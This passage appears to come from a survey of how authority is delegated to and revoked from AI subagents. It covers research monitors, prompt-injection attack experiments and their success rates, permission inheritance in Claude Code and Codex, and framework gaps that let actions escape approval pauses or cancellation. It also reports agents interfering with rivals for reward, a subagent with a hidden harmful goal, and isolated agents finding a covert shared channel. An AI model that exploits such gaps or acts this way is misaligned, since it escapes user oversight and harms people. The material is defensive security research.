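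With heartbeats, if the orchestrator loses its connection for half a minute, every subagent below it stops, including those doing nothing wrong. A hijacked parent can also keep sending heartbeats. Neither heartbeats nor short expiry would stop the six o'clock email, because the mail service accepted it while the credential was valid. Expiry limits how long a subagent can start new work, but work that an outside service has already accepted still needs a fence.

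Checking a central ledger before every action avoids the waiting time. Like DelegateGuard's monitor, Zhu and Wang's design for agents that copy or replace themselves refuses an action if any ancestor of the agent's grant has been revoked. A formatter that was offline during the revocation may come back online days later with a grant that still looks valid, but its next protected action fails. The ledger must be available whenever an agent acts, a dependence that Deochake set out to remove.

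Sometimes the orchestrator only suspects that a reviewer has been hijacked and doesn't want to destroy its work. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent received, D, from the part it may use at time t, E(t), and requires E(t) ⊆ D. A warning about the reviewer can shrink E(t) for the formatter, for example to read-only access, while their credentials stay valid. Other branches of the tree are unaffected. If information about the agents' condition is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples. The design relies on another system to detect the hijacking.

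### Ending authority does not undo its effects

None of these methods undoes past actions. System R comes closest, since revoking a grant also deletes views that a user built on a table they may no longer use. But its rule that everything should look as if the grant had never happened applies only to privileges and the views that depend on them, so it doesn't restore rows the user deleted.

Zhu and Wang's checker can also return a "quiescent" verdict after damage has been done. If the mail service sent the contract to a stranger before its fence went up, it issues a receipt for the email, and the checker can then correctly report that the grant has no remaining effect. The user can at least see from the receipt what was sent. Returning an agent to an earlier version doesn't undo its effects either. In Zhu and Wang's design for self-modifying agents, the restored version counts as a new agent,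 and any budget its predecessors spent stays spent. Otherwise, an agent could regain its spent budget by reverting to an earlier version.

Repairing damage requires its own authority. If the release writer has posted a confidential clause as a public comment, revoking its repository access also removes its permission to delete the comment, even though it is the agent best placed to do so. The orchestrator should therefore keep its own access for repairs, or give a new subagent a grant that covers only the deletion. Emails, payments and disclosures are hard to reverse even with such a grant, so requiring a delay or a person's approval before these actions protects the user better than revoking access quickly afterward.

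## Attack experiments on agents that delegate

The rules for narrowing and revoking grants hold no matter how the agents behave, as long as every action passes through a monitor. But a proof can't show how often agents will try to exceed their grants, how much harm they can do within those grants, or how much useful work the limits prevent. Researchers have to measure these by attacking working agents.

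*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates two events that such experiments can easily confuse. Suppose an agent requests a call q, and I is the set of calls that its task authorizes. The agent is compromised if q is outside I. Harm occurs only if the monitor also lets the call run:

C = 1 if q ∉ I, otherwise 0

H = C if the call runs, otherwise 0.

If a hostile clause leads the formatter to request that an email be sent to a stranger, and the monitor refuses, then C = 1 and H = 0. When two monitors are compared in the paper, both receive the same request. If the agent ran again for each monitor, it might make a different request, and the results might then differ because of the agent.

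### Tests that only a coding error could fail

Some of the most striking numbers come from tests that any correct program would pass. *Delegation Without Trust*, a paper by two employees of the security vendor VotalAI, simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the agents shared one broad credential, a compromised subagent could reach all 8,100. With a broker that narrowed each subagent's token and checked every call, it could reach 1.5 on average. But 1.5 is just the average size of the grants in the simulation, and a subagent granted 500 actions could have reached 500. The result does illustrate that a subagent's reach depends on its grant and stays the same as the company adds more systems.

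The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery test is mainly a check for bugs, since a random forgery has almost no chance of matching a keyed signature. One further attack succeeded because an attacker who could pass as the victim's process could use the victim's stolen token. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the system identifies processes. The tests did not use a language model, and VotalAI has not released the code.

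Several other perfect scores are of the same kind:

- Tran-Truong and colleagues ran scripted attacks against DelegateGuard, and it blocked all 45. They call this a conformance check, because each attack asked for something outside its grant.
- *Bounded Agents* includes 99 scripted chains of two to eight delegations, all of which ended as expected.
- Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried nine ways to widen a delegated AGENTCAP token or reuse it in an unrelated session, and the gateway refused all nine.

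*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) is the most explicit that its perfect blocking rate is a sanity check, since its monitor refuses exactly the actions that the experiment counts as violations. Such checks are worth running because a bug could stop a monitor from protecting anyone, but they don't show whether the rules are good enough.

### How often agents propose the attacker's action

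Tran-Truong and colleagues built their 45 attacked workflows from five office tasks, such as summarizing a contract or reviewing code. The attacker told the agent to send data outside, create a more powerful subagent or act after revocation, using instructions placed in a tool's output, in shared memory or in another agent's message. Two small open models played the subagent. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 workflows, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44.

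DelegateGuard blocked all these proposals, as its rules required. The result could have differed only if the models had resisted, which they almost never did. The test used no real tools, so the unprotected baseline counts each proposal as if it had run.

Attacks succeed less often against stronger models. *Bounded Agents* cites a public competition with 272,000 attack attempts on 13 frontier models, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so a low rate doesn't remove the need for a monitor.

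Tran-Truong and colleagues also ran a longer test, in which agents exchanged messages, learned why the monitor had refused an action and could try once more. The test had 45 runs with an attack and 45 without. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. In one email attack, the model repeated the forbidden request after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

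All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. There were only nine attacked code-review runs, so DelegateGuard failed in all of them, though it stopped every leak in the other four tasks. The average of 0.20 therefore depends on how many of the chosen tasks end with publicly readable output. A company whose agents mostly write public comments would get far less protection than the average suggests.

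*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a compromised reviewer in a pipeline whose last agent could change a real database in a sandbox. A routine that forged approvals took the reviewer's place. All the unsafe actions ran without protection, but none ran with a signed token and a separate policy check, even though the reviewer approved all of them.

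They then tested each of the two protections alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy check stopped every attack, but the token stopped none. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the key approved the action. If a hijacked reviewer can sign for its subagents, something the reviewer doesn't control has to check what it signs.

### What a monitor adds to an allowlist

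A plain allowlist, which names the destinations a workflow may use, is much simpler than a tree of grants. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared the two using 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. For example, in some attacks the agent passed the secret to a cooperating sibling through shared memory, and in others it hid the secret in a comment it was allowed to post. They added five cases in which a subagent acted after the user had canceled the task, and five in which it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

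| Protection | Leaks in 26 attacks | Ordinary tasks blocked, of 5 | Additional misuses allowed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Allowlist | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Search of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than the allowlist on leaks, and both missed the same three code-review attacks. The search caught every leak but also blocked four of the five ordinary tasks, because those tasks required sending confidential text to the user or to an internal note. The search also had an unrealistic advantage because it looked for a known marker that the researchers had planted in the secret.

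The ten additional cases favor DelegateGuard by design, because a static allowlist has no record of which tasks are still running or what data a message contains. A company could fix the first problem by deleting a task's allowlist when the user cancels the task. In a tree of subagents, though, it would also have to delete the allowlist of every descendant, which cascading revocation does automatically.

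*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison for access that outlasts its purpose. It concerns coding agents that need a file for one step but keep access to it for the rest of the task. The paper's monitor, PORTICO, starts an agent with a small set of files and commands. The agent can request others that the task's rules list in advance, and PORTICO withdraws them after a trusted event, such as the tests passing. The agent can't extend its access by claiming it still has work to do.

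The comparison system gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. In ten runs, both systems completed the task and stayed within scope. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to use the old access, while the comparison system allowed all ten. That difference was inevitable, but withdrawing access could also have broken the task, and in these runs it did not.

Santos-Grueiro also ran six cases in which a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used its access once and then read a hostile instruction to use it again. The cases covered changes to files and a code repository, as well as network requests. Without revocation, the model followed the instruction and carried out the forbidden action in all six cases. With PORTICO, none of the forbidden actions took place. Each case involved one agent rather than a tree of agents, but a formatter that remains active after delivering its summary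 creates the same risk.

### Theft, destruction and manipulation

*Bounded Agents* has the largest evaluation, with 3,154 instances. That total combines several kinds of test, including the 99 scripted chains and 1,454 checks run without a model. Two parts draw on the same AgentDojo tasks, so the instances are not all independent.

The most demanding part of the experiment inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. This treats the agent as fully compromised, so a model's ability to resist attacks can't improve the result.

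| Attack | Succeeded without protection | Succeeded with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Theft is the easiest attack to stop because it usually takes two steps, reading something private and then sending it out, and the policy forbids that combination. Manipulation may take only one step, which may be the same type of action as the one the user wants. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created a calendar event during a task that also required write permission. The monitor checks the type of action and the resource, but not the details of the event.

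The contrast is sharper on InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection cases. The monitor blocked all 544 attempts at data theft but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm. If the reviewer may send payments, for instance, a rule about combinations of actions won't stop it from paying the wrong person.

AGENTCAP checks such details. Its policy can require that a payment's recipient appear in trusted text, such as the user's request, and it refuses a recipient that appears only in a document the agent has read. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo and InjecAgent with live models:

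| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded: without → with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

These zeros are weaker evidence than the zeros in *Bounded Agents*, because here the model had to propose the attacker's action. GPT-5.4 resisted most attacks even without AGENTCAP. Some of the attacks that worked on GPT-4o used arguments or fields that the policy didn't cover, and GPT-5.4 may not have run into those gaps. Each figure also comes from a single run, so the small rise in completed tasks for GPT-4o on AgentDojo is hard to interpret.

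Other experiments confirm that combinations of permissions are dangerous. *CoSec* (2026) tested 13 agent configurations in 208 scenarios about privacy in groups and found that combining capabilities carried the highest risk. Asking another model to approve each action may not help. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and Jain (2026) gave nine language models pairs of runs that were acceptable separately but broke a policy together. The models approved nearly all the runs when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw both together.

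### One needless destination in the root grant

Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated their 45 scripted attacks with mistakes in the root grant, leaving the monitor unchanged. With a minimal grant, no attack succeeded. When they added one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. The other 15 failed because they relied on revoked access, which the monitor still refused.

Narrowing authority at each delegation doesn't help unless one of those delegations removes the address, because every descendant may receive whatever the root grant contains.

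Other mistakes were harmless or blocked legitimate work. Granting an unneeded operation made no difference because it added no new destination. Leaving out permission to transmit stopped all 45 ordinary tasks, which an administrator will notice quickly. An extra destination causes no trouble until somebody attacks, so companies should review the destinations in a root grant more carefully than anything else in it.

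Mistakes in other parts of a policy can do similar damage. In *Bounded Agents*, one missing pair let through two-fifths of the data thefts. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the policy classified two tools that export data as tools that only write it. The policy's rule against reading data and then sending it outside therefore never applied to those tools.

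### The cost in completed tasks

The slowest of these monitors takes a fraction of a millisecond to make each decision, while a model takes seconds to respond. The main drawback of the monitors is that agents can no longer finish some tasks.

*Bounded Agents* measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. When the monitor refused everything that needed a person's approval, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks. When the experiment simulated a person who gave that approval, the loss was 8.6 points. It varied by type of work:

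| Domain | No monitor | Approvals refused | Approvals given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack messages | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The smaller loss depends on someone being available and approving the right actions. Real people may take hours to answer or may approve an attack by mistake, and the experiment did not measure these delays or errors.

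When there was no attack, agents' task completion rate was 2.0 to 7.2 points lower with AGENTCAP. DelegateGuard blocked no ordinary task in the 90-run study, but that study covered only five kinds of task, each with one legitimate destination and a grant written to fit it. Everyday work is less predictable, so the losses on AgentDojo are probably a better guide to what would happen in practice.

Agents also complete fewer tasks when access is revoked early. In 185 runs of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro found that agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a plain allowlist. All the PORTICO runs stayed within scope, compared with 92% of the allowlist runs. When agents couldn't request more access, they completed only 21%, so most of the useful work depended on granting access when the agent needed it.

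The loss was larger in supplementary tests on real code repositories. Agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when they kept their access. Some grants ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for access again. But in the main test on real repositories, agents completed all 14 tasks under every arrangement. The loss seems to depend mostly on whether access is withdrawn at the right moment and whether agents have a way to regain it.

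Handwritten policies seem to reduce task completion less than policies a model generates. Two of these papers include comparisons with Progent, another system that checks tool calls against rules. With handwritten rules, Progent's completion rates were within two points of those of the system in *Bounded Agents*, and both systems blocked every attack in that comparison. With rules that GPT-4o generated for each task, agents using Progent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AGENTCAP, according to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao. The generated rules often failed to account for legitimate arguments and rejected them. The two comparisons used different models and different versions of Progent, so this is only suggestive. None of the papers measured how long it takes to write good rules by hand.

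An attacker can also stop useful work without gaining any access. Safin and colleagues put a false claim of approval in a document that their pipeline retrieved. The claim never led to an unsafe action, even without the authorization checks, but it made the reviewing agent so suspicious that it rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed the false claims cut the share rejected to 7.4%. The authorization checks couldn't help because they can only block actions, not restore those an agent has rejected.

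### Harm without an attack, and harm within the rules

Kanchi studied agents that no one had attacked. Two agents shared a limited resource, and each had an incident to resolve by a deadline. Each was explicitly assigned to its own incident but had technical permission to change the other's. Each agent's reward depended on doing better than the other.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent interfered with the other's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other missed a deadline it could have met in 15. With DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 24 and 14. When a monitor enforced the assignments, interference stopped and neither agent missed a deadline. Both agents then finished in all 40 runs with each model, up from 16 with Sonnet and 21 with DeepSeek. Limiting authority can therefore increase completed work when agents would otherwise interfere with each other.

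A related experiment suggests that the problem depends partly on how software presents the available actions. Agents never interfered with the other agent's resources when the list of suggested actions left them out, although they still had the tools to do so. When the list included interfering and its payoff, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, refused in all 100 of their runs across both environments. But their stated reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope, so these models might still exceed their assignment when nobody appears to suffer.

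Enforcement did not prevent one kind of harm, in which an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to jump the queue. The monitor allowed this because changing its own incident was part of the agent's assignment. When a second model judged each action in place of the monitor, one such exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. A caretaker or a narrowed grant would have the same weakness, because the agent uses only authority it was meant to have.

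A subagent can also do harm through its parent. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), which covers 1,890 tasks and 16 systems, one subagent had a hidden harmful goal, but only the orchestrator could act on the files. Changing how the subagent was identified could be enough to make the orchestrator follow its advice. Narrowing the subagent's grant doesn't prevent this, so the orchestrator's own grant needs limits too.

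### Models, tasks and trees that remain untested

Most of these results come from models well behind the current frontier. Santos-Grueiro tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, but on only three tasks each. Kanchi included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in some tests, but GPT-6 Astra returned no text on most calls, and the main test of defenses used only GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. A stronger model may be harder to hijack, but once hijacked it may also be better at finding a harmful sequence of actions that every rule allows.

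The tasks were short as well. PORTICO's main runs allowed four or six steps, depending on the task set, and DelegateGuard's agents had one chance to revise a refused action. An agent that works for days has more opportunities to use old access or to spread an attack over several sessions. *Bounded Agents* tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another, and the attack succeeded.

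No experiment let a model build its own deep tree of subagents. The chains of up to eight delegations were scripted, DelegateGuard's deepest arrangement had two levels of delegation, and Safin and colleagues used a fixed pipeline. In a real tree, the orchestrator decides how many subagents to spawn and what authority to give them. It might routinely pass on all the authority it has, which the rules permit, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

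Researchers have paid slightly more attention to cooperation between subagents. DelegateGuard stopped a scripted sibling from sending out a secret another agent had left in shared memory, because neither had a grant for an outside destination. *AuthorityLens* works out the smallest coalitions sufficient for each of 599 outcomes. But the attack tests in *Bounded Agents* assume that only one agent or tool is compromised, and researchers wrote its adaptive attacks in advance. A harder test would give several hijacked subagents a shared goal, let them learn from each refusal and count what they achieve together.

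## How shipped agent frameworks limit and stop subagents

Most of the monitors in these experiments are research prototypes. People who run subagents today mostly depend on the limits built into their coding agent or agent framework, so the default settings matter at least as much as the restrictions an expert could add.

### Claude Code

The built-in subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inherit the permission rules of the conversation that starts them, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. One of them, Explore, searches code and has no tools for writing or editing files, while the general-purpose one gets every tool that subagents can have. User-defined subagents also start with nearly all the main conversation's tools. Claude Code removes more tools from subagents that run in the background, but these can still edit files, run shell commands, fetch web pages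 and use every tool the session has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. If the mailbox is one of those services, a formatter with default settings can use it.

A user can limit a subagent's authority by listing its permitted or forbidden tools in its definition file. The formatter's file might permit only `Read`. These lists apply to whole tools, and Anthropic notes that an entry forbidding `git push` removes the entire shell tool. For finer control, the user can add a script that checks each command before it runs. Anthropic's example script allows database queries that read data and blocks those that change it. The script restricts access as the forwarder that passes on only `read` does, but it has to predict a command's effect from its text.

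Removing a tool from a subagent doesn't always remove the authority that went with it. A subagent that has a shell but no tools for writing or editing files can still change files through the shell, if the session's rules allow the command.

Users have less control over a subagent's permission mode, which determines when someone has to approve an action. If the main conversation is in a mode that approves some or all actions automatically, each subagent runs in the same mode, and Claude Code ignores any stricter mode set in the subagent's file. If the main conversation is in the ordinary mode, the mode in the file applies and can be more permissive than the parent's, for example by accepting file edits automatically. The file can also connect the subagent to MCP servers that the main conversation can't use.

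A child can therefore have access that its parent lacks, which DelegateGuard's rule for child grants would forbid. If a person wrote the subagent's file, that person granted the access, so no agent has exceeded its authority. But Claude can also write these files when a user asks, and Claude Code usually starts using a changed file within seconds, so companies should review the files as carefully as any other grant. When a subagent finishes, Claude Code disconnects any server defined in its file, which is much like Redell's automatic revocation.

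If a background subagent asks permission to run a command and the user approves it for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation. A request from the reviewer can therefore widen what the orchestrator may do without asking.

By default, subagents in Claude Code can spawn others up to three layers below the main conversation. At most 20 can normally run at once, but a session has no limit on the total. A user can prevent a subagent from delegating by removing its tool for starting agents. A user can also list the kinds of subagent that the top agent may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's own file. Claude can also start a "fork", which receives the whole conversation so far and exactly its parent's tools, much like Dennis and Van Horn's `fork`.

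Claude Code partly protects against agents requesting more authority from one another. No message from an agent counts as the user's approval or changes a subagent's permission settings. A subagent's report reaches the main conversation under a header stating that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The report may still mislead the orchestrator, and Anthropic warns that scanning reports is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can access.

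### Codex

OpenAI documents similar inheritance for its coding agent, Codex. Unless a subagent's own settings file changes them, it gets its parent's MCP servers and its parent's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on the computer. For example, the file can give a reviewer subagent a read-only sandbox. But when Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies the sandbox and approval choices the user made during the session, and these override the file. If the user has turned off the parent's protections, a reviewer marked read-only also runs without them.

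A user reported this limit in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*. The user posted a Codex-written summary of changes to their own plugins. It recommends running reviewers only under a read-only parent, because a child's settings file "cannot safely narrow a more powerful parent." This is one user's experience with one version, but it fits the official rule. The workaround is awkward when the orchestrator has to edit the repository but the reviewer should be unable to.

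Both companies may have chosen inheritance so that users who switch off approvals don't keep getting requests from subagents. But strict limits on a subagent would help most in those sessions.

According to an older version of OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, subagents could not spawn others unless the user raised a depth limit, and OpenAI warned that raising it could lead to repeated spawning. The current version lists a setting for the number of open agents but none for depth.

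| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default access | Nearly all the session's tools | The parent's sandbox and MCP servers |
| Ways to narrow one subagent | Tool lists and checking scripts; a stricter approval mode only in some sessions | A read-only sandbox, unless the user's choices during the session override it |
| Subagents that spawn others | Up to three layers by default | Off by default in the older documentation; no depth setting in the current one |

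In Claude Code, both the user and Claude can stop a subagent. Claude can restart a subagent it stopped by sending it a message, but Claude Code refuses the message if the user stopped the subagent, so the main agent can't simply overrule the user. A background subagent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends. In Codex, the user can ask the main agent to stop a subagent, and some versions have a panel for stopping it directly. In ChatGPT Work, a hosted OpenAI service, the web sidebar shows what each subagent is doing but has no control for stopping just one.

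### Frameworks that leave confinement to developers

*Delegation Without Trust* compares the defaults of three agent frameworks and MCP against eight requirements, including narrower authority at each delegation, revocation, and decisions made outside the model. Employees of VotalAI, which sells a product that supplies these controls, wrote both the paper and the requirements.

| System | How they examined it | Built-in confinement |
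|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran a workflow with a script in place of the model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP | Read the authorization specification | Partial |

In the LangGraph test, the framework carried out calls outside the agent's task. This is unsurprising because none of the three frameworks is presented as controlling authorization. Developers have to add a monitor themselves, and some applications built on these frameworks may already have one. The paper cites independent work with a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits.

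MCP supports short-lived access tokens and ties each token to a particular server, so a token for the contract store does not work at the mail server. But MCP has no rule that narrows authority when the reviewer delegates to the formatter, and no record of delegation between agents. The paper's two tables rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and audit, so the exact extent of its partial coverage is unclear.

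### An approval that pauses only one branch

Many frameworks let a developer pause a workflow until a person approves an action. If the framework pauses only the branch that needs approval, other branches in the same step keep running. For example, an orchestrator might run one branch that prompts the user to approve the job and another that emails the summary. The user would expect the email to wait for approval, but it would be sent before they answer and couldn't be recalled if they said no.

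In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six widely used frameworks pause both branches of a workflow when one is waiting for approval. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. Five frameworks can ask for approval before an action, and all five let the other branch act during the pause. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

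Khan also tested what happens when a workflow resumes, when someone cancels it and when it runs out of time:

| Framework | Another branch acts during the approval pause | An earlier action repeats after approval | An action finishes after cancellation | An action finishes after the reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
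| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval | No result | Yes | No, but the report comes late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation failures in the Python frameworks occurred when a tool ran on a separate thread. The framework reported to its caller that the run was over, but the thread kept running until it completed its action. Three of these frameworks cancelled the same work cleanly when it ran as ordinary asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code ran to completion after cancellation. A user who presses "stop" is unlikely to know which kind of tool the developer used.

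Timeouts varied more between frameworks. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow its built-in timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, so it never offers a timeout it can't enforce. When work runs past its deadline, CrewAI waits for it to finish before reporting the timeout, so the action has already taken effect. Neither LangGraph for Python nor Microsoft's framework had a timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested the usual way of adding one from outside.

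These frameworks arguably never promised to stop other branches. Khan calls the problem a mismatch between what the controls do and what their names and documentation lead people to expect, and leaves each framework's developers to decide whether it is a bug. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole graph rather than one branch, and one of its maintainers has filed an issue about a missing barrier for several approvals at once. If a branch that keeps running takes an irreversible action, the user has to live with the result whether the behavior is a bug or a design choice.

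Khan also ran 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions in parallel with the approval request in the same step ran. None of the 363 actions after the request on its own branch ran, nor did any of the 331 in later steps on other branches. Developers can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by placing every protected action after its approval request, as long as nobody later adds a parallel branch that bypasses the request.

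### How often live models trigger the failure

A scripted workflow shows that a failure is possible, but a live model may rarely plan actions in the order that causes it. Khan measured how often this happens, using ten tasks written to allow the problem. GPT-4o combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup in 14% of the runs where it called that action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rate depended heavily on the task, and on one cleanup task it was 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama 3.3 70B.

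Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, 100 times each per model. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action escaped the pause, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The test workflow always put the action beside the approval request, so a model that asked for the action together with a lookup was almost certain to escape approval, and this happened every time. The 215 runs therefore mainly measure how often these models made that combined request on three chosen tasks, not how often deployed agents escape an approval.

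On more ordinary tasks, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan tested GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the 71 turns that contained an action needing approval, neither model combined that action with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes in the same turn 9 times, while Claude never did.

This habit offers limited protection because models request several actions at once for some tasks. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. About two-fifths of τ-bench's retail tasks need at least two changes. The models are also well behind the current frontier, and newer ones that do more in parallel to save time could trigger the failure more often.

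Some of these failures seem to affect real users. Khan found 13 direct reports on the public issue trackers of three projects, covering repeated actions, cancellation and the handling of several approvals. None describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding, though a user might easily not notice this or blame the tool instead.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that any framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only the one that asks the user for a decision has to accept a trade-off. It can delay the other branches' actions, which slows the work somewhat, or it can let them take effect before the user decides. The remaining option is to send every action through a checkpoint that holds it until the user decides, so the branches can keep working but their actions have no outside effect yet.

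SoundGate, Khan's checkpoint, runs as a separate program. Before a tool sends an email or makes a payment, the tool submits the action to SoundGate with IDs for the run and the action. SoundGate holds actions that need approval, keeps rejected ones blocked, and refuses to release the same action twice or accept new requests from a cancelled run. In the email example, the second branch can still submit the email, but SoundGate holds it while the user decides.

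SoundGate let no action escape in the 1,200 live runs and blocked the failures Khan had measured in all six frameworks. It refused no legitimate changes in the τ-bench tasks and added about a millisecond to each. Like the repaired caretaker, SoundGate keeps the decision in one place, but an email it has already released for later sending would still need a fence at the mail service.

The guarantee applies only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can still act during a pause. Khan also used the operating system to block network connections that bypass the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting silently. A tool can still change a file that another program then acts on, and preventing that requires separate restrictions on files and shared memory.

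### Stopping agents after bad data has spread

A stop button can work perfectly and still stop the wrong agents. Suppose the reviewer copies a wrong date into its summary, and the formatter and the release writer read the summary before anyone notices. Cancelling only the reviewer leaves the other two ready to act on the wrong date, while cancelling the whole job discards work that didn't depend on the date.

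*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off. It tested the stop controls of LangGraph, A2A (Google's protocol for communication between agents) and its own system, Airlock, on the same workflows and faults. Airlock records which agents have read which data, so it can completely pause the agents that a fault has reached or block only selected actions by them. Each control received an alert that correctly identified the source of the fault. A run counted as contained if no action based on the bad data took effect at a protected destination after the alert.

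| Control | Contained: bad data | Contained: agents that also spawn tasks and take undeclared actions | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty data | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block the data and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | No median given |
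| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause affected agents | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Airlock: block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

When A2A cancelled only the faulty agent, every action that escaped cancellation came from another agent that had already read the faulty agent's output. Returning to a checkpoint in LangGraph eventually completed nearly all the healthy work, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions, which is harmless for a command to a lamp but not for a payment.

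The comparison favors Airlock in some ways. Zhan and colleagues built both the test and the winning system, and these runs used scripted workers as the agents. Real alerts can also come late or identify the wrong agent. The basic trade-off is still convincing, because a control that keeps no record of who read what can't distinguish affected agents from healthy ones. In a separate test with language models controlling lamps in real rooms, Airlock stopped every wrong action after the alert.

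In a larger test, which spread a workflow of 63 agents over up to 63 simulated sites, Airlock's central record fell up to 91 seconds behind. Wrong actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs, though Airlock never falsely reported that it had contained the fault.

Airlock also relies on every message and action passing through its own software. If agents can exchange data outside the recorded channels, it may miss some of the agents a fault has reached. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had found a shared channel and used it to work together. Zhan and colleagues cite this incident as a reason for better containment.

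### Defaults, versions and real use

The evidence about coding agents comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which describes how inheritance should work but can't reveal bugs in the code that enforces it. Khan looked for such bugs in frameworks by testing them. A single repeatable failure is enough to disprove a promise to stop every action, but a clean result covers only the version and setup tested. Khan could not test hosted platforms, because outsiders can't inspect how they run.

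Findings of either kind go out of date quickly. Until version 2.1.238, Claude Code connected to MCP servers named in a project's subagent files without checking that the user trusted the folder. AutoGen, one of the frameworks in VotalAI's comparison, is now in maintenance mode, and Khan tested its successor.

Documentation and tests of this kind don't show how people configure their agents. A company can give each subagent a short list of tools or run the same product with approvals switched off. Researchers would need records from deployments to find out how much authority subagents hold in practice, including what each subagent received, what it used and what it could still do after somebody stopped it.
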